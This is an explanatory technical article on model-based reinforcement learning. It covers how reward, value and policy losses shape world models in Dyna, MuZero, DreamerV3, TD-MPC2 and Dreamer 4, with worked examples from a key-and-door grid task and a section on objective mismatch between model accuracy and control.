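# Reward-shaped world models in model-based reinforcement learning

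## What are the parts of a model-based agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical signal called the reward. Some agents learn only which actions tend to lead to reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose actions or to improve how it chooses them. Researchers usually describe its parts as a world model that makes the predictions, a value function that estimates future reward, a policy that gives the probability of each action, and a planner that compares possible futures.

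Two examples of this design are MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari video games, and Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside their own models. Both train several parts together, so reward influences what the model learns. The model may then describe the environment broadly, or only what matters for collecting reward the way the agent usually does.

### States, rewards and values

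At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. Strictly, a state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Agents seldom observe all of this, so a neural network condenses their observations, such as a camera image or part of a map, into a summary called the latent state. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

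The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step is multiplied by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The value function v(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. The same state can therefore have a higher value under a better policy.

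Values at neighbouring states constrain each other, because the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The Bellman update turns this fact into a calculation. It takes any estimate v and produces a revised one:

v(s) ← Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The inner sum averages over the environment's possible responses to an action, and the outer sum averages over the actions the policy may choose. If γ is below 1, repeating the update in every state makes v converge to the true value function of π. Replacing the outer average with a maximum over actions gives the value of the best possible policy. An agent does not know p and r, so a model-based agent computes v using estimates from its learned world model.

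### A key, a door and a ball

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small, standard test environment, illustrates how the agent's parts divide the work. The agent moves about a grid, picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a green goal square. It can turn, step forward and handle objects, and it sees only a seven-by-seven window of cells. It gets no reward for the key or the door, only for reaching the goal. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward as 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the limit, so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55.

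For easier arithmetic, let the goal pay exactly 1 and let a discount of 0.9 penalise delay. Let a ball also roll about the room at random, blocking nothing and earning nothing. Suppose the agent stands facing the key, ten actions from the goal by the shortest route, and the first of these actions is to pick the key up. A planner that looks one step ahead compares the options like this:

| Action | Next state (from the model) | Reward (from the model) | Value of next state (from the value function) | Reward + 0.9 × value (from the planner) |
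|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Key in hand, nine actions left | 0 | 0.430 | 0.387 |
| Step forward | No change, the key is in the way | 0 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| Turn left | Facing away from the key, eleven actions left | 0 | 0.349 | 0.314 |

The model predicts no reward for any of the three actions, so it cannot rank them by itself. The value function rates situations but does not predict which action leads to which situation. The planner combines the two and selects the key. With a poor value function, the planner would have to search ten steps ahead here to find any predicted reward.

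*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that treating them as one hides where failures come from. An agent that keeps walking into the locked door could have any of three faults, each needing a different repair: its model may wrongly predict that the door opens without a key, its value function may overrate the squares beside the door, or its planner may stop searching too early.

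If the ball can occupy any of twenty cells, it multiplies the number of states by twenty, but its position doesn't change the best achievable return. A value function can therefore ignore the ball without losing accuracy, while a model that has to predict the next image must keep track of it.

### Planning while acting and planning while training

A planner can run at two times. Decision-time planning happens after the agent sees a state and before it acts, as in the table above. In model-predictive control, a classic decision-time method from engineering, the agent optimises a sequence of actions from the current state, carries out the start of the sequence and then plans again. Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses, grows a tree of possible futures and spends more of its simulations on the promising branches.

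Background planning uses the model to train a policy or a value function before the agent has to act. The original example is Richard Sutton's Dyna, introduced in 1990. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states that "no planning intervenes between perception and action."

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna as a loop in which each pass is either real or hypothetical. The program picks a state (the current one, if the pass is real) and draws an action from the policy. It then gets the next state and reward from the world in a real pass, or from the model in a hypothetical one. A real pass also updates the model. Both kinds of pass then move the value of the starting state towards r + γv(s′) and make the chosen action more or less likely according to the error in that value.

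Sutton tried this on a maze of six by nine cells with a reward of 1 at the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the agent generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, it improved far more slowly. Halfway through its second trip, it had learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent that used hypothetical steps had learned useful moves for most of the maze, working back from the goal. The maze was small enough for a table with one entry per state, which Sutton listed among the limits of the result.

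*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) credits decision-time planners with fast adaptation to new situations, though they may fall short where rewards are rare or the task needs long-term reasoning. Background planners learn from less real experience, but their policies can fail in situations unlike those in training. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two in domains that demand quick responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms, but modern forms of decision-time planning could match or beat modern background planning, both while the agent was still learning and when it had to transfer to a changed task.

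Many current agents do both, so the labels overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero as a decision-time planner, and MuZero does search before it moves. But it also trains its policy to reproduce the results of the search, as Hamrick and colleagues explain, and that policy guides the next search. A trained MuZero can therefore pick a good action either by searching or directly from its policy.

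### How reward gets into the model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition does not require the model to include reward. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *World Models*). Reward can shape such a model in three ways.

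Reward shapes the model most directly through the model's own loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the reward predictor reads the same latent state as the rest of the model, reducing its errors pushes that state to encode whatever helps to predict reward. In the example, that means the key, the door and the distance to the goal. The strength of the effect depends on what else the loss contains. Dreamer also trains its latent state to reconstruct the observation, which includes the ball. If the loss contained only reward prediction, training would not push the network to keep track of the ball.

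Value and policy estimates can also shape the model. Training adjusts each weight in a neural network using gradients, which measure how the weight affects the error. When the value and policy estimates read the model's latent state and all the parts train together, errors in those estimates also adjust the model's weights. Hamrick and colleagues note that MuZero's dynamics model is trained only to predict future rewards, values and policies, not observations. Unlike rewards and the true transition probability p(s′|s, a), a value always depends on a policy, so a model that learns by predicting values may take on features of the policy that produced them.

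The third way reward can shape a model is through its data, even when the model's loss contains no reward. A policy that seeks reward decides which states the agent visits, and the model learns only from those. Dyna is a clear example because its policy, value function and world model learn by separate processes. In one experiment, Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn a long path through a maze to the goal, then opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Two versions never found the shortcut because they kept to the path that worked, so they never tried the newly open cells or corrected the model's record of them. The third version found it with the help of a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time, equal to a small constant times the square root of the number of steps since the last try. On the unchanged maze, however, this version collected reward at a slightly lower rate because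 it kept exploring.

When Sutton instead blocked a short path that the agents had learned and opened a longer one, both versions based on Q-learning (a method that stores one value for each pair of state and action) found the detour after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus. In those agents, an overly optimistic model led the policy to states that exposed the model's errors. Overly pessimistic errors can last indefinitely because they keep the policy away from the states that would expose them.

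### What separation would offer, and how to test for it

Whether these parts are really separate matters to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In his 2021 essay *My AGI Threat Model*, Steven Byrnes assumes that an advanced AI would have a planner that uses the world model to predict what would happen and the value function to judge it. An overseer of such a system could read the world model to learn what the agent predicts, and could inspect the value function or replace it to change what the agent pursues without altering its knowledge. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* divides the system slightly differently, into a world model, a general-purpose search and a "targeting process" that supplies the goal, and it assigns most of the work of alignment to the targeting process.

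Even with a clean division, designers could not write the goal in directly, because they write the reward function and the agent learns its value function from experience. A newsletter summary in the comments on *My AGI Threat Model* therefore splits the problem into outer alignment, which means the reward function captures the designer's intent, and inner alignment, which means the value function matches the reward the agent will actually obtain. Inner alignment could fail if, for example, the green square sat in the same corner of every training room, because a value function that rated the corner highly would fit the data as well as one that rated the square highly.

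*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that world models offer a more structured path to transparency than end-to-end policies because they represent the environment's dynamics explicitly. In agents built on language models, by contrast, any world model is usually scattered across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect and update (*Agentic Cognitive Depth*, 2026).

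The argument from transparency depends on the component called "model" containing little besides a model. *Agentic World Modeling* maintains that the roles of model and planner remain distinct even where training couples dynamics and policy, as in Dreamer. This is true of the roles, since the program still calls one function to predict and another to choose, but it doesn't establish what each function has learned. Zhu points out that a policy, a model of what an action leads to, and a model of which action produced a given change can all be conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. One network could represent all three, and a network labelled as one of them could have learned part of another.

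Three practical tests help show what a world model represents. The first checks whether the model is correct for policies other than the one it was trained with. An experimenter feeds it actions that the trained policy would rarely choose, such as walking away from the key into the far corner, and compares its predictions with what the environment does. If the predictions are wrong, the corner may be missing from the data, or the loss may have given the network no reason to represent it. More exploration fixes only the first problem.

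The second test is whether one part can be changed while the others are kept. *Agentic World Modeling* describes using different planners with the same dynamics, and different dynamics with the same planner. For alignment, the most revealing change is a new goal. Suppose the reward now comes from touching the ball. If the model's latent state still represents the ball, only the value function and policy have to be relearned. But if the latent state stopped representing the ball during training, the old model is useless for the new goal, even if the code keeps the parts separate.

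The third test removes the planner and checks whether behaviour changes. Hamrick and colleagues built variants of MuZero to do this. Some search before acting, while others take actions straight from the policy prior, the probabilities that the network proposes before any search. A large change means that the search contributes something the policy lacks. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because the policy may have absorbed the results of earlier searches or the task may never have needed a search. The result also depends on when the planner is removed. Dyna never plans before acting, so switching off its planner after training doesn't change its behaviour. Switching it off during training leaves an agent that has learned only one useful move by the middle of its second trip.

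## How do MuZero and Dreamer train their models, values and planners?

MuZero and Dreamer have similar parts but differ in when they plan and in which errors are used to update the model. MuZero searches before it moves and trains its whole network on one summed loss. DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, acts without searching and trains its policy on experience generated by its model. A third agent, TD-MPC2, controls simulated robots. Like MuZero, it plans before acting, but its actions are continuous, so it can't list them all as a chess program can.

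### From AlphaZero to MuZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), used a simulator that contained the rules to work out the position after each move, and a neural network to estimate the policy and value for that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a learned network.

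AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the real position it is playing from. Deeper in the search tree, nothing blocks illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give them little probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

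Earlier work introduced the idea of training a model through its values. The Predictron learned an internal model whose predicted rewards added up to the right value, but the model did not include actions. The Value Prediction Network added actions and a simple lookahead search, but it predicted no policy, so its search relied only on values.

### One MuZero decision

MuZero's network has three functions. The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state, the dynamics function g predicts what an action does to that state, and the prediction function f reads a policy and a value from it:

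s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscript k counts imagined steps. In Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and actions. The dynamics function returns a single next state, so this version of MuZero cannot directly represent several possible outcomes of one action.

The search starts from s⁰ and runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation walks down the tree, and in every latent state s that it passes, it takes the action with the highest score:

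score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a from state s in earlier simulations, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. N(s) is the sum of N(s, a) over all actions, and P(s, a) is the policy prior. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Suppose MuZero controls the agent that stands facing the key, ten actions from the goal, and its prior still wrongly favours stepping forward. MuZero rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the three values computed earlier for this situation (0.387, 0.349 and 0.314) span the tree's whole range, the scores after 16 simulations might look like this:

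| Action | Policy prior | Visits so far | Rescaled Q | Second term of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Step forward | 0.7 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Most of the early simulations moved forward because of the prior, but the next one will pick up the key. As the search tries an action more often, the prior adds less to that action's score, so the score depends more on the estimated value.

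When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried before, it calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, and f once to get the policy and value of that state. It then adds up the discounted rewards along its path and the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update the average Q of every action on the path.

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a real action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. In Atari, T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. If 30 of the 50 simulations had picked up the key, 15 had stepped forward and 5 had turned left, MuZero would pick up the key 60% of the time at the start of training and 94% near the end.

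### One MuZero training step

In MuZero, some processes play games with a recent copy of the network while another trains the network on stored games. For board games, the store holds the latest million games. Each entry includes the observations, actions, rewards and search results at each move.

A training step starts at a stored position. The program encodes that position's observations with h, then applies g five times in a row, using the actions the agent actually took. It applies f to the starting state and to each of the five predicted states. It never encodes the later observations, so there are targets only for the rewards, values and policies that the network predicts from these states, not for the predicted states themselves.

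The reward target is the observed reward u. The policy target π is the share of the search's visits that each action received, which distils the search into the policy prior. In board games the value target z is the final result, counted as −1, 0 or 1. Atari games can last for half an hour, so there the target combines ten observed rewards with ν, the search's own value estimate ten steps later:

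zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The loss adds up the errors at the starting state and at all five steps after it:

Lₜ = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three ℓ terms measure the errors in reward, value and policy. The last term penalises large weights θ, and its constant c is unrelated to the c in the search rule. The gradient of the value error at the third step passes back through f, three applications of g, and then h. The search receives no gradient because its only role in training is to supply targets.

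In the key example, nearly all the training signal has to come from these value and policy errors. The goal is ten actions away, so all five rewards in the training step are zero, and a model that always predicts zero reward makes no reward error. But if the agent took the shortest route, the value targets rise from 0.387 at the start to 0.656 after five steps. To match them, the predicted latent states have to encode that picking up the key brought the goal closer.

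Board games have no rewards before the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss for them. Apart from the penalty on large weights, only errors in the predicted values and policies train MuZero's dynamics function in Go, chess and shogi.

This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go without knowing the rules. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero with a smaller network, which had 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) instead of 20. On 57 Atari games, scored so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. The previous best agent, R2D2, had no model and scored 1,921% with almost twice as much experience.

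### Reanalysing old games

A stored game's observations, actions and rewards stay correct as long as the environment doesn't change, but its search results become outdated as the network improves. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, therefore revisits old positions and repeats the search with the latest weights. It uses the new search result as the policy target in 80% of updates, and a recent copy of the network provides a new estimate for the value target.

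Reanalysis lets the agent learn more from each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues drew two training samples per state on average, instead of 0.1, and cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter to avoid overfitting. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the full-scale agent's data, this variant reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best earlier agent with that budget.

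If the searches can be repeated, the agent can in principle keep learning after it stops playing. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) applied this idea in MuZero Unplugged, which can learn from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment. It set new records in Atari when training was limited to 200 million frames, and it beat earlier offline methods on a benchmark of Atari and continuous control. But if the repeated search comes to favour an action that is rare in the recordings, an offline agent cannot try it to check the model's predictions.

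### How DreamerV3 learns its model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state hₜ summarizes the past, and zₜ is a sample from a set of discrete codes that describe the current observation xₜ. At each real step, a sequence model computes hₜ from the previous state and action, and an encoder then uses hₜ and xₜ to produce zₜ. During imagination there is no observation to encode, so a dynamics predictor predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. Other small networks use both parts of the state to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

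The world model trains on stored sequences of 64 steps with this loss:

total = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss covers the observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The other two losses compare the encoder's distribution over codes, q, with the dynamics predictor's guess, p. They both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and they differ only in which side may change:

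dynamics loss = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

representation loss = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The operator sg ("stop gradient") treats its argument as fixed, so the dynamics loss moves the guess towards the encoding, while the representation loss moves the encoding towards something easier to guess. The representation loss has the smaller weight because the model could otherwise make its predictions easy by encoding almost nothing. The floor of 1 also helps prevent this, because once the divergence drops below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both losses have zero gradient and only the prediction loss shapes the state.

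These losses conflict in the example of the randomly rolling ball. Suppose the ball is equally likely to land in any of twenty cells at each step. The dynamics predictor's best option is to give each cell a probability of one in twenty, so encoding the ball's exact position adds at least ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the loss at every step. The representation loss therefore pushes the encoder to drop the ball, while the reconstruction loss pushes it to keep the ball so that the image can be drawn correctly. MuZero's loss has no counterpart to either term.

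### How DreamerV3 learns to act

In Dreamer, the policy is called the actor and the value function the critic. To choose an action in the real environment, Dreamer updates the latent state with the new observation and samples from the actor, without searching. Planning happens during training, as in Sutton's Dyna, but with a neural network instead of Dyna's table of states.

The program starts from latent states computed from stored experience and lets the world model and the actor continue from there for 15 steps. The model supplies latent states, rewards and continuation signals, and the actor supplies the actions. The program then computes a return for each imagined step, starting from the end of the rollout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the rule in roughly this form:

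Rₜ = rₜ + γₜ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁ ]

The discount γₜ is 0.997, reduced if the model predicts that the episode will end. With λ = 0, the rule is a one-step Bellman target that uses the critic's estimate of the next state. With λ = 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only for the final state of the rollout. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95, which over 15 steps puts about half of the critic's weight on the final state and spreads the rest over the states before it. If the goal is 20 actions away, a 15-step rollout can't reach the reward, so the actor can learn about it only through the critic.

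The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor makes a sampled action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. Dreamer divides large returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles so that one setting of this bonus works for every task.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. With 200 million Atari frames, it outscored MuZero while using a fraction of the computation. In the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes a long chain of tools and materials, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones. All the agents they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples to copy. By the end of training, though, agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

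### TD-MPC2 plans over continuous actions

MuZero's original search keeps a count for each action, so it needs a finite list of actions. A simulated dog in one of the standard robot benchmarks has no such list, because each of its actions consists of 38 continuous numbers. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) instead samples whole sequences of actions and gradually improves the distribution it samples from.

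For each decision, TD-MPC2 draws 512 sequences of three actions, a few of them from its policy prior. It runs each sequence through the model and scores it by the predicted rewards plus the estimated value at the end. It then shifts the mean and spread of the distribution towards the best 64 sequences and draws again. After six rounds, or eight for bodies with many joints, it carries out the first action and uses the rest only as a starting point for the next decision. Six rounds take about 9,000 simulated steps per action, compared with at most 50 calls to the dynamics function in MuZero's Atari searches. Because the sequences are only three steps long, the value function has to account for all later rewards.

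TD-MPC2 trains its model on reward, value and self-prediction errors, without reconstructing observations. As in MuZero, the program encodes one observation and then rolls the model forward through the recorded actions. The self-prediction loss trains each predicted latent state to match the encoder's output for the observation that actually followed, whereas MuZero's predicted states have no targets of their own.

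TD-MPC2 also trains its policy prior differently from MuZero. MuZero trains the prior to imitate the search, while TD-MPC2 trains it to choose actions to which the value function assigns high values, with a bonus for randomness. The value function estimates the return from following this prior. TD-MPC2 uses the planner to collect data and choose actions, but it doesn't train either network to match the planner's choices.

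TD-MPC2 learned faster than DreamerV3 and reached better final results across 104 control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Hansen and colleagues also trained agents of different sizes on recordings from 80 tasks at once. The average score rose from 16.0 out of 100 with one million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. In 2023 they still called extending TD-MPC2 to discrete actions an open problem, and they credited DreamerV3 with strong results on tasks with such actions.

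### Dreamer 4 and other recent systems

DreamerV3 trains all its parts at the same time while it interacts with the environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which trains them in sequence and needs no interaction. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players.

The first phase uses no rewards. A network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them. The program then freezes the tokenizer and trains a large transformer to predict the compressed frames. The transformer receives a noisy version of each frame, along with the players' actions, and learns to recover the clean version.

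The second phase adds a policy and a reward predictor. The policy learns to imitate the players on a given task, such as mining iron, and the reward predictor learns to recognise success. Training on the video loss continues so that the model keeps what it has learned. In the third phase the model generates imagined play, and reinforcement learning improves the policy beyond imitation. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version that imitated humans.

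Two precautions in this design keep the agent's goals from biasing the model's predictions. The transformer receives the task through agent tokens, extra inputs that can draw on everything else in the network but that nothing else can draw on. Predictions of the future can therefore depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its task. Half of each training batch consists of successful play, to give the policy and reward predictor more to learn from. Hafner and colleagues also restrict the video loss to the other half, a uniform sample of all the recordings, because a model that learned from the successful half as well would tend to predict success too often.

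In 1,000 hour-long test episodes of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recordings. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. DreamerV3's 0.4% diamond rate isn't directly comparable, because its episodes were shorter and it could craft items with a single command, while Dreamer 4 had to use the game's menus with a mouse.

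Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Other recent work is closer to the earlier designs. Simulus, from *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), also acts without planning. It adds a reward for exploration and replays some memories more often than others. On three benchmarks, it had the best results among world-model agents that don't plan, given the same amount of experience. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2026) introduces Newt, an agent that takes language instructions, and a benchmark of 200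 control tasks to train it on. Like large language models, Newt is pretrained broadly and then trained more lightly with reinforcement learning, but its reinforcement learning takes place online.

### Which loss changes which part

The table shows which components receive gradients from each loss. The "encoder" is the component that turns observations into latent states (the tokenizer in Dreamer 4), and the "dynamics" is the component that computes the next latent state.

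| Agent | Loss | Encoder | Dynamics | Reward predictor | Value function | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward (Atari only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| MuZero | Value | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| MuZero | Policy | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction | Yes | Sequence model | – | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Reward | Yes | Sequence model | Yes | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Dynamics divergence | Through earlier steps | Yes | – | – | – |
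| DreamerV3 | Representation divergence | Yes | Sequence model | – | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Critic, imagined rollouts | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| DreamerV3 | Critic, stored experience | Probably | Probably | – | Yes | – |
| DreamerV3 | Actor | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | Self-prediction | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| TD-MPC2 | Value | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
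| TD-MPC2 | Policy | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | Tokenizer reconstruction | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Dreamer 4 | Video prediction | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Dreamer 4 | Reward, second phase | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Dreamer 4 | Imitation, second phase | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | Value, third phase | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Dreamer 4 | Policy, third phase | – | – | – | – | Yes |

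MuZero is the clearest case of a reward-shaped world model. As its paper describes, a single loss trains all the weights, so value and policy errors directly update the dynamics model. TD-MPC2 is an intermediate case. Hansen and colleagues let value errors update its model but use the policy loss to update only the policy's weights.

Dreamer trains its world model, actor and critic side by side, but in the DreamerV3 equations each has its own weights and loss. On imagined rollouts, the actor and critic learn from the model's predictions without changing the model. The actor still affects the model by choosing which experience the agent collects. Some descriptions of Dreamer can give the impression that it works like MuZero. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), for instance, calls it an end-to-end system that jointly optimises the world model, actor and critic.

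However, Dreamer also trains the critic on stored experience, using a second loss with a weight of 0.3, because rewards are hard to predict in some environments. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the latent state, which implies that value errors normally do reach it, probably through this second loss. Whether they do may also depend on the version of the code. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 code continues to change and its settings can differ from the paper's. Dreamer's actor loss and its critic loss on imagined experience do not change the world model, but values may still influence it.

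In Dreamer 4's second training phase, learning to imitate the players changes the same transformer that predicts the video, so information about how people play can enter the model's weights. In the third phase, the transformer stays frozen, and reinforcement learning changes only the small networks that produce policies and values. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole transformer in this phase helped slightly but took more computation. They also had to keep applying the video, imitation and reward losses so that the transformer would continue to perform its earlier functions while the policy improved.

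## Why can a more accurate model make worse decisions?

DreamerV3 trains its world model largely to reconstruct observations and predict its own latent states, but the agent needs the model for choosing actions. A model can improve at prediction without becoming more useful for decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. They describe the usual method as two separate optimisations:

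Training: choose the model p̂ that maximises Σ log p̂(s′|s, a) over the recorded steps

Control: choose the actions that maximise the expected sum of r(s, a) under p̂

Reward appears only in the second line. During training, a mistake about the door counts no more than an equally large mistake about the ball. Accuracy and good decisions can come apart for several reasons, which the room with the key, the door and the ball illustrates:

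- The model may spend its limited capacity on the ball and predict the door less well as a result.
- It may be right at almost every step but wrong when the agent picks up the key, which happens only once per episode.
- Small errors may build up as the model works from its own predictions. If each step has an independent 5% chance of putting the agent in the wrong cell, a 15-step rollout stays correct only 46% of the time.
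- The data may come from the wrong states. An agent that wandered at random near its starting point has recorded little about the area beyond the door.
- The planner may search until it finds a route that works only in the model, such as a path through a wall.

### The experiments behind the name

Lambert and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and in half cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah with PETS, an agent that predicts the next state with probabilistic networks and plans by sampling action sequences. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to a dataset with the reward the agent earned using that model.

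Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward, though with a wide scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear relationship on data from the whole space. In cartpole, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from when prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

Lambert and colleagues then tried to make a model worse for control without making it less accurate. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and used an evolutionary search to adjust its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search lowered the reward while heavily penalising any loss of likelihood. The altered model earned a reward of 98, although its likelihood rose slightly. Its planned actions looked much like the original's except around one time step. The experiment shows that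 such models exist close to good ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them, because this one was found by a deliberate search.

Model-based reinforcement learning took likelihood as a training target from system identification, where engineers gather plentiful data from the full range of states and actions before applying the model to a task. Likelihood is a sensible target under those conditions, but reinforcement learning agents try to learn from little data, most of it from states on the way to one goal.

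Lambert and colleagues first tried to fix this by giving each training example a weight that shrank exponentially with its distance from an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but made results more variable with large datasets. Training only on examples very close to the expert's trajectory also hurt performance, because the planner's randomness pushed the cart into states the model hadn't been trained on. The method also needs an expert trajectory in advance, which an agent learning a new task doesn't have.

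### What accuracy guarantees

The case for training on accuracy rests on a theorem called the simulation lemma, which limits how wrong a model's estimate of a policy can be. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for data that a different policy collected. If J(π) is the policy's true expected return and Ĵ(π) is its return in the model, then

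|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ [√2 γR / (1 − γ)²] × (√ε₁ + 2√ε₂)

Here R is the largest possible size of a reward, ε₁ bounds the model's average error on the states in the data, and ε₂ bounds how far π departs from the behaviour policy. Both bounds use the KL divergence.

This guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is about 127R, but two returns can differ by at most 20R, so the bound becomes uninformative once ε₁ exceeds about 0.025, even for the policy that collected the data. The second term remains even when the model is perfect on all the recorded states. An agent has to depart from its old policy to improve on it, and accuracy on the old data then guarantees less.

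### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests whether the location of a model's errors matters more than their size. The test uses an eight-by-eight grid with a key, a door and a goal, where a perfect plan takes 11 to 13 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, including two objects that move at random, much like the ball.

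They measured how much each number matters by changing it alone and averaging the resulting change in the optimal value. This gives weights wⱼ that are zero for every distraction. Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), applies the weights to the squared errors in a ten-step rollout and averages over many starting states:

DRPE = average of (1/10) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²
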